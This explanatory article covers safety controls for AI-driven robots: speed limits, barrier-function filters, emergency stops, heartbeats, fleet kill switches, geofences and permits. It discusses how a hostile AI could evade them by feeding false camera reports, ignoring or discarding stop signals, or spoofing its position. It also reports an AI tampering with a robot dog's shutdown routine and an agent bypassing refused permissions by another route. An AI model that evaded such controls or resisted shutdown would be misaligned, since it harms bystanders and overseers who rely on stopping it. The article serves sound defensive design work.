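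A basic distance sensor cannot tell a person from a carton, and the robot works within 1.45 m of cartons all day. The controller can therefore treat every object as a person. It allows 1.5 m/s when nothing is within 1.45 m and otherwise limits the hands to a speed at which a bump does no harm. By the contact formula, that is 0.63 m/s for an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg, or 0.28 m/s if the arm could trap someone against the shelf. Reaching for a box would then take two to five times as long. With an effective mass of 1.4 kg, the trapping limit rises to about 0.75 m/s, and reaching takes twice as long. A builder who uses a light arm therefore doesn't have to rely on a program that recognises people.

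### Slowing down before a boundary

The limits described so far switch from one speed to another. A safety filter instead adjusts the command continuously and as little as possible. Most current designs are based on control barrier functions.

In one dimension it takes a few lines. Let h be the distance left to a boundary and v the speed of approach, so that h shrinks at the rate v. The filter enforces

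v ≤ αh

where α is a constant the builder chooses. With α = 2 per second, a request for 1.5 m/s passes unchanged until the hand is 0.75 m from the boundary. At 0.5 m the filter cuts it to 1.0 m/s, and at 0.1 m to 0.2 m/s. The speed falls along with the distance, so at the fastest permitted approach h decays as e^(−αt). From 0.5 m, the hand would be 7 cm away after one second and 1 cm away after two, and it would never quite arrive.

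The general form replaces distance with any function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive in the safe region and zero on its edge. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, write the robot's motion as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f describes how the state changes without a command and g how the command alters it. The filter then picks the u closest to what the AI asked for, subject to

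dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

In one dimension, dh/dt is −v, which gives the first rule again. Close to a wall, the filter removes only the part of the motion directed into the wall, so the hand can still slide along it.

The proof that the robot stays in the safe region is sound, but it holds only under conditions that a real robot may not meet.

The sensors must either measure the distance to the boundary correctly or underestimate it. If they overestimate it by 10 cm, the filter lets the hand reach the true boundary at 0.2 m/s.

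The robot also has to be able to brake as hard as the rule demands. Following v = αh from 1.5 m/s requires a deceleration of α × 1.5, or 3 m/s² when α is 2. The warehouse robot can brake at 3.75 m/s², since it stops from 1.5 m/s in 0.4 seconds. Agarwal's filter for a table-top arm uses α = 10. On the warehouse robot, that value would start slowing the hand only 15 cm out and would require 15 m/s², four times what the brakes can do.

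The filter's model of the robot, including its load, must also be accurate. A filter tuned for an empty hand will overestimate how quickly the arm can stop when holding a 15 kg box.

Finally, there has to be a command that the rule permits. If a person walks towards the hand at 1.6 m/s, the rule becomes v ≤ αh − 1.6. At 0.5 m this gives v ≤ −0.6, so the hand has to retreat at 0.6 m/s or faster, which it can't do if there is a shelf behind it. When no command is permitted, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, fall back on an emergency stop. Agarwal's implementation executes the AI's original command and logs it, which may be acceptable in a laboratory but would be a serious flaw in a product.

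### Filters under robot foundation models

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say they were the first to put a control barrier function under a robot foundation model. They also built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm does household tasks with obstacles close to its target or in its path. Their filter uses a vision-language model to identify the most dangerous obstacle, encloses it in an ellipsoid and keeps the gripper out of that space. With π0.5 choosing the movements, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 82.9 to 31.1 per cent. The filter itself took about a third of a millisecond per step.

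This filter protected only the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues cover the whole arm and anything it holds. Their program turns depth readings into a three-dimensional grid of occupied cells, then computes a function h that is zero on every surface and positive in the space between. It applies the barrier condition at points spread over the arm and the held object. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 76.9 to 8.8 per cent. When the team applied the condition only to the arm, the figure was 23.3 per cent, so the held object accounted for most of the remaining collisions in that case.

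Moving obstacles are harder to handle than stationary ones. In Park and colleagues' tests, once the obstacles began to move, a filter that had located them only at the start did little better than no filter. Their version updates the positions at every step. Agarwal instead follows one moving hazard with an image-tracking method that needs little computation, and guards the gripper, wrist and forearm.

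| Filter under π0.5, in simulation | Obstacles | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | 83% → 31% | 58% → 68% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% |
| Park and colleagues (average of four task groups) | Moving | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Agarwal (average of six conditions) | Mostly moving | 66% → 27% | 63% → 61% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the teams counted collisions differently. Agarwal counts any episode in which the hazard moves more than a millimetre as a collision. If only recorded contacts are counted, the drop is from 54 to 13 per cent.

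A filter can raise the number of completed tasks, because an unfiltered arm often knocks something over and then can't reach its target. But protection can also reduce completions. Wilkinson and colleagues reran Hu's filter under their own rules and found that it had three times as many collisions as theirs but completed 68 per cent of tasks, compared with 56 per cent for theirs. In their tests with varied target objects, completions fell from 50 per cent without a filter to 39 per cent with one, sometimes because the AI kept reaching for something the filter prevented it from touching.

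There is little evidence from real robots. Agarwal's small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs and completed 11 placements with the filter, compared with 11 of 16 runs and 13 placements without it. Wilkinson and colleagues showed an arm moving a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball got in its way, but they reported no collision rate for this demonstration.

These are large improvements on a very bad baseline. The benchmark deliberately puts obstacles in the way, so collision rates would be lower in a tidy warehouse. But a safety function at the second-highest performance level must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, and the best of these filters allowed a collision in about one episode in eleven. Hu and colleagues blame their remaining collisions mainly on perception. Agarwal's results suggest that perception is only part of the problem. In the condition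 where the hazard moved 30 cm away, giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion cut collisions only from 22 to 18 per cent.

None of these filters is a separate safety controller, either. Wilkinson's grid calculation ran on a powerful graphics card, and Agarwal's filter shared a laptop with the AI. Park's filter reads signals inside the AI model to find out which object the AI is about to approach, then stops treating that object as an obstacle. This lets a robot pick things up, but if the AI were about to approach a person's hand that the tracker had been following as an object, the filter would stop protecting the hand. These filters therefore suit an AI that makes mistakes, but a hostile AI could get around at least some of them. It seems best to run the filter alongside the AI, where it can prevent most collisions without stopping the robot's work, and to keep the cruder safety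 controller underneath for when the filter fails.

### Harms that geometry cannot detect

Simple code can check all the rules above because they reduce to distances, speeds and forces. It can't check "Do not hand a knife to a toddler", because the movement itself looks harmless, as with the kettle and the gas valve. To enforce that rule, a program has to recognise a knife and a toddler, and only machine-learning programs can do so reliably enough to be useful.

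*Open questions in physical AI safety*, a forum post, calls the two kinds of problem action safety and decision safety. It describes action safety as well handled by existing methods, which seems too generous given the collision rates above, but it correctly identifies decision safety as the newer problem. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) instead describes a spectrum, along which judgements depend increasingly on context and the harm can arrive later. For instance, a robot might set a cardboard box down in front of a space heater without touching anything it shouldn't, and a fire could start an hour after it leaves.

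Several groups use AI models to translate the meaning of a scene into physical limits on the robot's motion. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) first uses a vision-language model to decide whether the robot should reject the task outright. If not, the model lists pairs of objects that must not come together and the positions to avoid. The program then finds those objects in the depth image, builds a risk zone around them and steers the arm clear. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) similarly works out rules from camera images and enforces them on the robot's continuous motion. In both designs, simple code can check whether the robot stays within the limits, but there is no comparable check on whether the model identified the right hazards. If the model omits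 a heater, the arm could avoid every listed zone and still put a box in front of the heater.

*HazardArena* (2026) measures how often such judgements go wrong. It gave two vision-language models the scene and the instruction, then asked them to allow or refuse a robot's action. The smaller model caught 87 per cent of the unsafe scenes and wrongly refused 15 per cent of the safe ones. The larger one caught 83 per cent and wrongly refused 14 per cent.

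Those error rates would be hard to tolerate in daily use. If one instruction in a thousand were unsafe, the smaller model would wrongly refuse about 150 of every thousand, and fewer than one refusal in 150 would be justified. Staff would soon start overriding it. Both models are fairly small by current standards. A stronger model would probably do better, but it would need more computing power on the robot or a network connection.

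A judge of this kind may also be easy to deceive, because the larger model relied mostly on the wording of the instruction, which an attacker can choose. It still caught 92 per cent of unsafe scenes when given the instruction without the image, but 24 per cent when given the image alone.

A learned judge can still be useful if it can only add restrictions. It may slow the robot, shrink its working area or refuse a task, but it may never relax a limit in the safety controller. Its errors can then waste people's time, but they can't make the robot more dangerous than it would be without the judge. If the judge misses the danger, the knife might still reach the toddler, but only at a speed and force the controller allows.

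### Halos and the case for a better-informed controller

In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) launched Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software that puts AI computing and safety functions on one platform. NVIDIA describes a "safety island" on the chip, a small processor with its own power supply, clock and connections, physically isolated from the part that runs the AI. An additional safety microcontroller collects reports of hardware errors, and a watchdog monitors the graphics processor. Builders can also run a calculation on two different kinds of processor and compare the results. These features resemble the two-channel controller described above, with far more computing power next to it.

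The main difference is what the safety computer receives. NVIDIA's Amit Goel told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that Mint republished, that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often and "with much higher context". In one Halos design, cameras around a building feed an AI program that tracks people and vehicles and reports events, such as a person entering a marked area. A second program discards events that arrive late or with too little confidence. The rest go to the safety island, where a simple program with a fixed list of states can stop a robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off its onboard safety functions.

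NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's own sensors mistake the trailer walls and the cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the safety island mutes the forklift's onboard protection so that it can work at full speed. The safety island restores the protection if someone steps into the area, or if a monitoring program finds that a camera is blocked or the lighting has changed so much that the AI's output may be unreliable.

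A well-informed controller may prevent more injuries than a crude one because people may use it more. A controller that stops for every wall costs its owner money and gets in people's way, which gives them a motive to disable it. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the safety concept for the forklift.

But the design lets an AI's output loosen a limit. Isolating the safety island protects its program from tampering, but its decisions still depend on whether the events it receives are true. The monitoring program can catch dim lights and lost connections, though it may not catch an AI that is confidently wrong about an ordinary-looking scene. A hijacker or hostile AI that controlled the computer processing the camera images could also report an empty loading area and have the forklift's protection switched off. A basic controller with its own distance sensor would avoid this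 problem because it would not take reports from that computer.

Halos is also at an early stage. At launch, NVIDIA offered the software only as early access, and TÜV Rheinland was still checking whether the main components were ready for certification. The first adopter, the humanoid maker Agility, is building the chip and core software into its system for detecting people. Its work on how its robot stops is separate. Hannover Messe's *Safety Becomes the Key to the Physical AI Era* describes Halos as an architecture and a set of tools, with no guarantee of safety.

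Builders could keep most of the benefit by requiring confirmation from a second, simpler source before any limit loosens. At the trailer, a light beam across the entrance could be wired directly to the forklift's safety controller, which would mute the protection only if the beam is unbroken and the cameras give an all-clear. The beam cannot detect someone already inside, so a worker would have to check the trailer and press a button before loading starts. This check would take perhaps a minute per trailer. With these safeguards, no error or deception by the AI could switch off the protection on its own.

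## Designing a stop that works and is safe

A safety controller can cut torque to a robot's motors, but a robot that loses torque mid-stride falls over. Designers therefore have to plan what the robot does in the second or two before the power goes off and what position it ends up in. They also have to decide who or what can trigger the stop, and from where.

### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

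| Category | What the machine does | What the warehouse robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Drop to the floor |
| 1 | Stops under control, then cuts power | Halt, kneel and switch off |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps power | Stand still and go on balancing |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, and the builder chooses between them after assessing the risks. Category 2 does not qualify because it leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set them moving again.

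Two laboratory robots show the difference between categories 0 and 1, though their manuals don't use the terms. In Agilent's *Stopping the robot in an emergency*, pressing a red button on a handset cuts the robot's power immediately. Agilent's *Stopping the robot motors* describes a software command that slows an arm to a halt before cutting the power. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a button closer to category 2, which stops the robot's drive motors but keeps their torque on so that the robot does not slide down a slope. A brake that a spring closes whenever the power fails would hold the robot on the slope with its motors off.

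### When cutting the power is the hazard

A walking robot needs power to stay upright, so it can fall when the power is cut. Machine safety usually assumes that a machine without power is harmless, as with a saw blade that spins down or a factory arm whose brakes lock its joints. If the warehouse robot's knees lost all torque at once, its centre of mass could drop the full 0.9 m in as little as 0.43 seconds, the time of a free fall from that height. Gearbox friction would slow it somewhat, but a bystander would barely have time to step back.

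Manuals for walking robots tell users to support the robot before cutting its power. Kangaroo, a two-legged research robot, has a red button on its body and another on a remote control, either of which cuts power to every motor. Kangaroo documentation's *Emergency Halt Procedure* tells users always to secure the robot with a crane or other support before pressing either button. The humanoid maker Fourier also tells users to suspend its robot before switching it off, and warns that the legs may move uncontrollably if users lift it while it is in walking mode. These rules are sensible in a laboratory, but someone who needs to stop a robot walking towards them cannot attach it to a crane first.

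Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility, said at a trade show in 2025 that her industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability" (Tech Briefs, 2025).

### Kneeling, folding, locking and keeping clear

Kneeling brings the robot down while its motors still work. If the warehouse robot's centre of mass ends up 0.4 m above the floor, a later fall can release about 275 joules instead of 620, and if the robot kneels with a wide enough base, it won't tip over. But kneeling takes a second or more, and the legs and balance program must still work.

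Neura's controlled collapse, described in the Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished, is for when a joint has failed and the robot can't recover its balance. If the warehouse robot is 1.7 m tall and topples stiffly, it can hit anything in a circle of about 9 square metres. Folding within half a metre of its feet would shrink that circle to less than 1 square metre.

A cruder version needs no software. A relay connects the windings of each unpowered motor to one another, so any movement of the joint generates a current that resists the movement. The legs then give way more slowly, but nothing controls which way the robot falls.

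A robot with a low wheeled base stays upright without power, so a category 0 stop with spring-closed brakes is usually safe, although whatever the arms are holding may still be a hazard.

Satyress, a Californian start-up, proposes stopping a robot by locking its joints. It has published instructions for disabling ThreeHalves, its remote-controlled robot with a human-like upper body on four legs. ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) describes brakes and pin locks that immobilise the machine if its systems fail. They engage when air pressure drops, as a lorry's parking brakes do, so anyone can trigger them by piercing the air tanks in the chest and back with a knife or a bullet. That is a last resort, and according to CzechCrunch's *Dvoumetrový robot s rohy a motorovou pilou budí děs i pohoršení*, the operator should first try to freeze the robot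 remotely. The Debrief's *Centaur Robot* also mentions an ordinary emergency stop button.

A stop like this would work whatever the software was doing. It suits four-legged robots, because a two-legged one that locked in mid-stride would topple. GameStar's *Der riesige Zentauren-Roboter mit der Kettensäge* reports that a coupling at the wrist supplies the robot's tools with electricity, so locking the joints would not by itself stop a chainsaw. The idea is also untested. The founder says the prototype has no working legs yet, according to Newsbeast's *Viral το τρομακτικό ρομπότ-«κένταυρος» με αλυσοπρίονο*.

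Keeping people away is the only safeguard that still works when everything on the robot has failed. For the 1.7 m robot, this means a clear space of at least 1.7 m on every side, plus the distance it travels before falling. A fence guarantees that space but prevents the robot from working alongside people.

### How Agility's stop developed

Agility Robotics has tried several of these approaches with Digit, a humanoid that moves containers in warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that by the third version of the robot, the only safety function was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over when communication with the controller failed, so a lost connection that was supposed to make the robot safe created a new danger.

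Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot, where it could step in if the main software had a bug or made a bad decision. It also added a handheld pendant for the customer's staff and a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before the power goes off or if communication is lost. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the controller's safety functions meet performance level d, the second-highest grade. That grade alone doesn't show that the software balancing the robot during the stop is equally reliable. Agility did not consider these measures enough and kept every robot it deployed behind barriers.

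In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a robot it wants to operate without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. It can also move out of the way or stand still while someone passes. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*, the robot slows as a person gets closer, then stops, sits or switches off its motors. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that Agility's chief technology officer wants to get away from a robot that simply shuts off and needs restarting.

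A graded response reduces the time lost to false alarms, because a step to the side delays the warehouse by a few seconds and a full shutdown delays it by minutes. It also requires better perception from the robot. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* says that a separate safety controller triggers the responses, but AI programs help detect people, so the robot may not respond to a person they miss. The robot weighs 129 kg, and if its centre of mass is as high as the warehouse robot's, a fall would release about 1,100 joules. Customers will not get early access until the first half of 2027, so the evidence so far comes mostly from Agility.

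### Who controls the robot while it kneels

In a category 1 stop, the motors stay powered until the robot is on the ground, and some program has to coordinate the movement. If that program runs on the AI's computer, a software crash could leave the robot standing, and a hostile AI could use the time before the power is cut to do something else.

Motor drives offer a standard function for this called safe stop 1. The safety controller orders the stop and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the controller removes the torque, whatever the robot is doing. If kneeling takes 1.5 seconds, the builder might set the timer to 2 seconds. If the AI ignored the order, the warehouse robot could then walk at most another 2 m before collapsing.

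The controller can also check that the robot is slowing as planned. If the robot should slow evenly from 1 m/s to zero in 1.5 seconds, its speed after half a second should be about 0.67 m/s. If the controller detects that the robot is still walking at full speed then, it could cut the torque after the robot has travelled only half a metre. The robot would fall, which is dangerous near people, but a hostile AI would have half a second to act instead of two. A builder who expects mostly faults, rather than a hostile AI, might allow the full two seconds because kneeling slowly is safer than falling.

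### Buttons, pendants and radio signals

The simplest trigger is a button on the robot, wired to the safety controller. It needs no radio or training, but the person pressing it has to come within reach of the arms and stand where the robot may fall. FutureParty's *Humanoid Robots Get Kill Switches*, a newsletter item based on reporting by The Information, notes a debate over whether an accessible button is the safest option.

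Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* shows a button on the rear of the company's RBQ robot, away from the direction it normally walks. The manual also tells users to allow about 1 m for the robot to stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. Grabbing a robot is no substitute for pressing a button, and the University of Melbourne's *Operational Health & Safety* tells users of its robot dog never to try to physically restrain it.

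People can press stop buttons on walls and pillars without approaching a robot. Each button can stop all the robots in its area, so nobody has to work out which robot is misbehaving.

A pendant lets a trained person stop the robot from a few metres away. Many pendants for industrial robots have a three-position switch, and the robot moves only while the operator holds it in the middle position. Letting go or clenching the hand in fright stops the robot. This works well when someone is testing or teaching one robot, but a person supervising fifty robots can't hold a pendant for each.

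A wireless stop signal has a longer range, but it may not reach the robot. Steel shelving can block it, the transmitter's battery may be flat, or a hijacker can jam the frequency. If the message passes through the AI's computer, a hostile AI can discard it.

### A heartbeat

A heartbeat is a short message that a transmitter sends at regular intervals. The safety controller lets the robot move only while these messages keep arriving, so blocking the signal stops the robot instead of preventing a stop. The University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop* describes a robot that stops when its wireless emergency stop loses its connection.

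Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1 m/s and receives a heartbeat signal every 50 milliseconds. Its controller declares the link lost after four missed signals, and the robot then takes 1.5 seconds to kneel, slowing evenly as it does.

| Time since the last beat | Event | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The last beat arrives and the link fails | 0 m |
| 0.05 s | First miss | 0.05 m |
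| 0.20 s | Fourth miss; the controller starts the stop | 0.20 m |
| 1.70 s | The robot is kneeling and its motors are off | 0.95 m |

Nearly four-fifths of the distance comes from the kneel, so shortening the kneel helps more than speeding up the heartbeat. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 2.7 m in the same 1.7 seconds. Someone who was 3.5 m away when the link failed could therefore reach the robot before it finished kneeling.

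Declaring a loss sooner would shorten the stopping distance only slightly and cause many more false stops. Suppose the radio randomly loses one in a hundred of the 576,000 beats in an eight-hour shift. A controller that reacted to two misses in a row would stop the robot about 57 times a shift. One that waited for three would stop it about once every two shifts, and one that waited for four, about once in 175 shifts. Waiting for each extra miss lets the robot walk only 5 cm further. Real losses tend to come in bursts, such as when the robot passes behind a steel rack, so a builder would have to measure them on site before choosing the number.

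A heartbeat also has to be hard to fake. If every beat were the same, an attacker could record one and replay it indefinitely. Each beat needs a sequence number and a cryptographic signature, which the safety controller checks with a key that the AI's computer can't read. Many industrial safety protocols number their messages and add a checksum. This catches corrupted or missing messages but offers little protection against forgery, because anyone who knows the protocol can calculate the checksum.

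An uninterrupted heartbeat shows only that the transmitter is working, and it would continue even if the supervisor had fallen asleep or gone home. The transmitter could require someone to press a key every half hour, but people soon learn to press such keys without paying attention.

### Stopping a whole fleet

Local buttons are of little use if thousands of robots on many sites misbehave at once. Vermeer and colleagues worry about this because robots of the same type share the same software flaws. A fleet-wide stop could halt them all before anyone knew which ones an attacker controlled. One policy the researchers suggest considering would require robots to carry wireless receivers that trigger a safe shutdown.

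A key that can stop every robot is a target for theft, and the damage a thief could do depends on which commands the robots' receivers accept. If they accept only the order to stop, a thief could shut down a warehouse but could not steer the robots in it. Vermeer and colleagues also propose an encrypted link through which authorised people could direct robots away from hazards, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. This link would be more useful in ordinary emergencies, but anyone who stole its key could also direct the robots.

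It seems best to keep the stop and steering links separate, with the stop receiver wired to the safety controller and the steering link never able to override it. Vermeer and colleagues also propose banning all other wireless reception and allowing software updates only by cable at authorised charging stations, both of which would help. Giving each site its own keys would limit the effects of a theft to that site, but it would also make a worldwide stop slower and leave open the question of who should hold the keys.

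A stop can do harm even when the right person orders it. Suppose a thousand warehouse robots kneel at once. Some will be in doorways or on fire escape routes, and a 70 kg machine with locked joints is hard to drag aside. If ten trained workers each need three minutes to check and restart a robot, restarting them all will take five hours. That delay might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt deliveries.

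Carrying a load makes it harder for the robot to kneel safely. A 15 kg box held half a metre in front of the warehouse robot's centre of mass moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 9 cm, and the robot tips over its toes at 12 cm. It would have to pull the box against its chest before kneeling. A gripper that needs power to grip will drop the box when the power goes off. A gripper held shut by a spring will keep the box but may also trap someone's fingers, so it needs a release lever that people can work by hand.

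If a robot is stopped while helping a patient from a bed to a chair, it could injure the patient by falling or kneeling. The safe state is probably to hold still on spring-closed brakes until a nurse lowers the patient with a manual release, as many patient hoists allow. This works for one robot, but if twenty robots stopped mid-lift in a hospital with five nurses on duty, some patients would be left hanging for several minutes.

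A fleet stop could give a robot that is holding someone a few extra seconds to finish lowering the person. A hostile AI could exploit that exception by falsely reporting that a robot is holding someone. The safety controller should therefore grant the extra time only if its own load sensor confirms the weight, and should let the robot lower the person but make no other movement.

### Where a stopping robot should go

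Vermeer and colleagues say a malfunctioning robot's first priority should be to avoid people, followed by avoiding critical infrastructure and then moving to a safe area to await repair. A robot that wanders into a crowded square can stand still until its path is clear, but a drone can't hover indefinitely. It needs somewhere to land or, failing that, somewhere to crash without killing anyone or destroying anything vital. Transmitters at a site could signal to robots which areas to avoid and where to shut down.

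The order makes sense for a robot with a broken gripper or a low battery, because it can still navigate. It works badly for a hijacked robot, because moving to a safe area takes power and navigation, and the hijacker would control both for the whole journey. A ground robot that may be hijacked should stop where it is, even if it blocks an aisle. A drone has no equally good option, though a simple, separate flight controller with a few stored landing sites would at least take the decision away from the AI.

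### How stops fail in use

A stop can meet its specification and still fail on the warehouse floor. The signs are often visible beforehand.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the button | Staff have to pass the robot's arms to get to it | Add buttons on walls and exits |
| The stop passes through the AI's software | It doesn't work when the AI's computer is off | Wire it to the safety controller |
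| False alarms wear out the staff | Tape over sensors, or an override key left in place | Find the cause of each stop, and use gentler responses first |
| The robot moves off after a reset | It heads for its old destination | Clear the task and require a separate start command |

If the AI may be hostile, the most serious of these problems is a stop that passes through the AI's software. A red button in an app can look just like a hardware stop but only send a request that the AI's computer has to carry out. In one experiment, an AI controlling a robot dog tampered with this kind of shutdown routine.

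False alarms are more common, and their harm builds up slowly. The Hertfordshire robot can stop because someone has stepped too close, even if the robot isn't moving. One such stop is harmless, but after twenty in a morning, a worker with a quota has good reason to look for the override. The same manual warns that after a reset the robot may immediately set off for its previous goal, which could be where the person who pressed the button is standing.

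### How strict the rules should be

Robot makers disagree about how much of this to require. According to FutureParty, their representatives meet every quarter through the trade association A3 to work out common standards for humanoids, and the talks have been contentious. Some want to put safety above all, while others fear that heavy-handed rules will stifle innovation.

Agility publicly supports strict safety rules. It argues that companies whose demonstration robots bump into or strike people have not made safety a priority in their designs. Tech Briefs reported that an Agility employee also leads the project for ISO 25785-1, the planned international standard for robots that balance actively. Agility has a commercial interest in strict rules, which would favour a maker that has already paid for a controlled stop. Its argument is still sound, because a customer can't judge a stop from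 a video.

Robot makers who worry about heavy-handed rules have a point when a rule prescribes how a robot must stop. A strict rule that every emergency stop must cut power instantly would make two-legged robots more dangerous. A rule could instead require a robot carrying its heaviest load to reach a stable, unpowered position within a stated time and distance, with the AI's computer switched off. A wheeled robot would pass easily, and one that kneels to stop might pass. A robot that failed would have to stay behind a fence.

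## Limiting what the robot may decide without a person

A robot with light arms, a reliable safety controller and a good stop function can still turn the wrong valve or throw away the wrong box. Bounded autonomy is meant to prevent such actions. The builder has to define the bounds in terms that something other than the AI can check. A rule like "Ask before doing anything risky" would not work, because the AI would decide what counts as risky.

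### A domain for the warehouse robot

Engineers of self-driving cars already set limits of this kind, called operational design domains. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, defines one as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include area, time of day and type of road. *Safe-SDL* (2026) adapts the idea to laboratories where an AI runs the experiments.

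The warehouse robot's domain needs more dimensions than a car's because the robot handles objects that a car only drives past. This sample domain is for a robot that moves cartons.

| Dimension | What the robot may do without asking | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Work in aisles 1 to 12 | Radio beacons that the safety controller receives directly |
| Time | Work during a shift for which it has a permit | A clock in the safety controller |
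| Task | Move closed cartons of up to 15 kg between shelves and pallets | A program that checks each task against a list, and a load sensor |
| Tools | Use none | Paddle grippers and locked tool cupboards |
| People nearby | Walk at 1 m/s in an empty aisle and 0.35 m/s in an occupied one | Distance sensors and the safety controller |
| Reversibility | Do anything a worker could undo within five minutes | A person's approval, and locks on valves and switches |
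| Its own software | Change nothing | An update port that works only while a person turns a key |

Simple devices can enforce the limits on place, time, weight and distance to people. The limits on task and reversibility need either a program that interprets the scene or an obstacle outside the robot, such as a padlock on a gas valve. An outside obstacle is better where it is practical, because it works even if the program misinterprets the scene.

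The comparison with cars is loose. Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* points out that a car stays on the road and moves in few directions, while a general-purpose humanoid has to go wherever people go. *Road Vehicles*, an international standard for writing driving domains, treats the domain of a car that can drive anywhere as unlimited. A humanoid sold for any job also has an unlimited domain, so the buyer would have to write one for each site.

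### Geofences and beacons

A geofence is a boundary that a program compares with the robot's estimated position. It has to lie inside the real boundary, because the robot needs room to stop. At 1 m/s, the warehouse robot covers 0.1 m before it reacts and 0.75 m while it kneels. If its position estimate can be wrong by 0.3 m, the geofence has to be 1.15 m inside the real boundary.

Many indoor robots work out their position from cameras and a map, often on the same computer that runs the AI. A hostile AI on that computer could take the robot out of the building while reporting that it was still in aisle 3. Beacons avoid this problem if their signals go straight to the safety controller.

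Vermeer and colleagues propose beacons that signal robots to keep away from places such as oil refineries. If the robot's receiver is broken or someone has wrapped it in foil, the robot misses the signal and keeps going. With a keep-in beacon, the robot may move only while it receives the signal, as with the heartbeat described earlier. A warehouse can use keep-in beacons for its own robots, but a refinery can use only keep-out beacons against other people's robots. Both kinds work only while the robot's program responds to them, and a manufacturer can remove a geofence in an update, as the drone maker DJI has done.

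### Lists of permitted tasks

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage check for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The check first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The forbidden list comes first so that a broad permission cannot override a specific ban. For the warehouse robot, lifting a person might be forbidden and moving a carton allowed, while picking up broken glass would go to the supervisor.

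If the AI plans in named steps, such as "take carton 4417 to shelf C2", a small program can check each step by looking up the carton and the shelf. A robot foundation model that goes straight from camera images to joint angles produces no such step, and the joint angles don't show whether the hand is reaching for a carton or a fuse box. Builders therefore have to keep a stage between the images and the joint angles where the next step is expressed as one of a fixed set.

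*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* warns that a robot can also produce a plausible plan and then act against it. Independent sensors can catch some mismatches, for instance when the robot announces that it will lift an 8 kg carton and the load sensor reads 14 kg.

An agent that is refused permission may try another way to get the same result, because agents are designed to look for alternatives. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examines how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents. One interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent continue by another route. Similarly, a warehouse robot that may not open a fire door might push a trolley against it instead. A second attempt at the same result should therefore halt the task until a person has reviewed it.

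### Permits that run out

A permit is a signed message that lists the robot's area, its tasks and an expiry time. When the permit expires, the robot puts down its load and kneels. Unlike a heartbeat, a permit shows that someone decided this robot should work today. Self-driving cars have a related safeguard. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, several of the seven US companies covered said their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach remote staff in time.

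Permits limit how long a hijacker can use a robot. If someone takes control at a random moment, an eight-hour permit leaves them four hours on average, and a one-hour permit leaves them 30 minutes. But staff would have to renew hourly permits eight times a shift and would soon automate the renewals, so the permit would no longer record a person's decision.

Loading one permit per shift from a supervisor's key card seems a reasonable compromise. It also needs no network, and Alt and colleagues point out that a permanent connection to a fleet is a security risk.

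### One supervisor and twenty robots

Approval is the hardest of these mechanisms to scale. Suppose one person supervises 20 warehouse robots. Each performs 600 actions an hour, or one every six seconds, and sends 1 per cent of them for approval:

20 × 600 × 0.01 = 120 decisions an hour

The supervisor receives one request every 30 seconds for the whole shift. If each decision takes 20 seconds and requests arrive at random, a request waits 20 seconds on average before the supervisor gets to it. Each robot then stands idle for an average of 40 seconds six times an hour, about 7 per cent of its working time.

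That could be acceptable in a warehouse, but requests also come in bursts. If the lights fail and all 20 robots send requests at once, the last one waits nearly seven minutes for an answer.

Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut left traffic signals dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Some robotaxis were blocking one another, and Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may be difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

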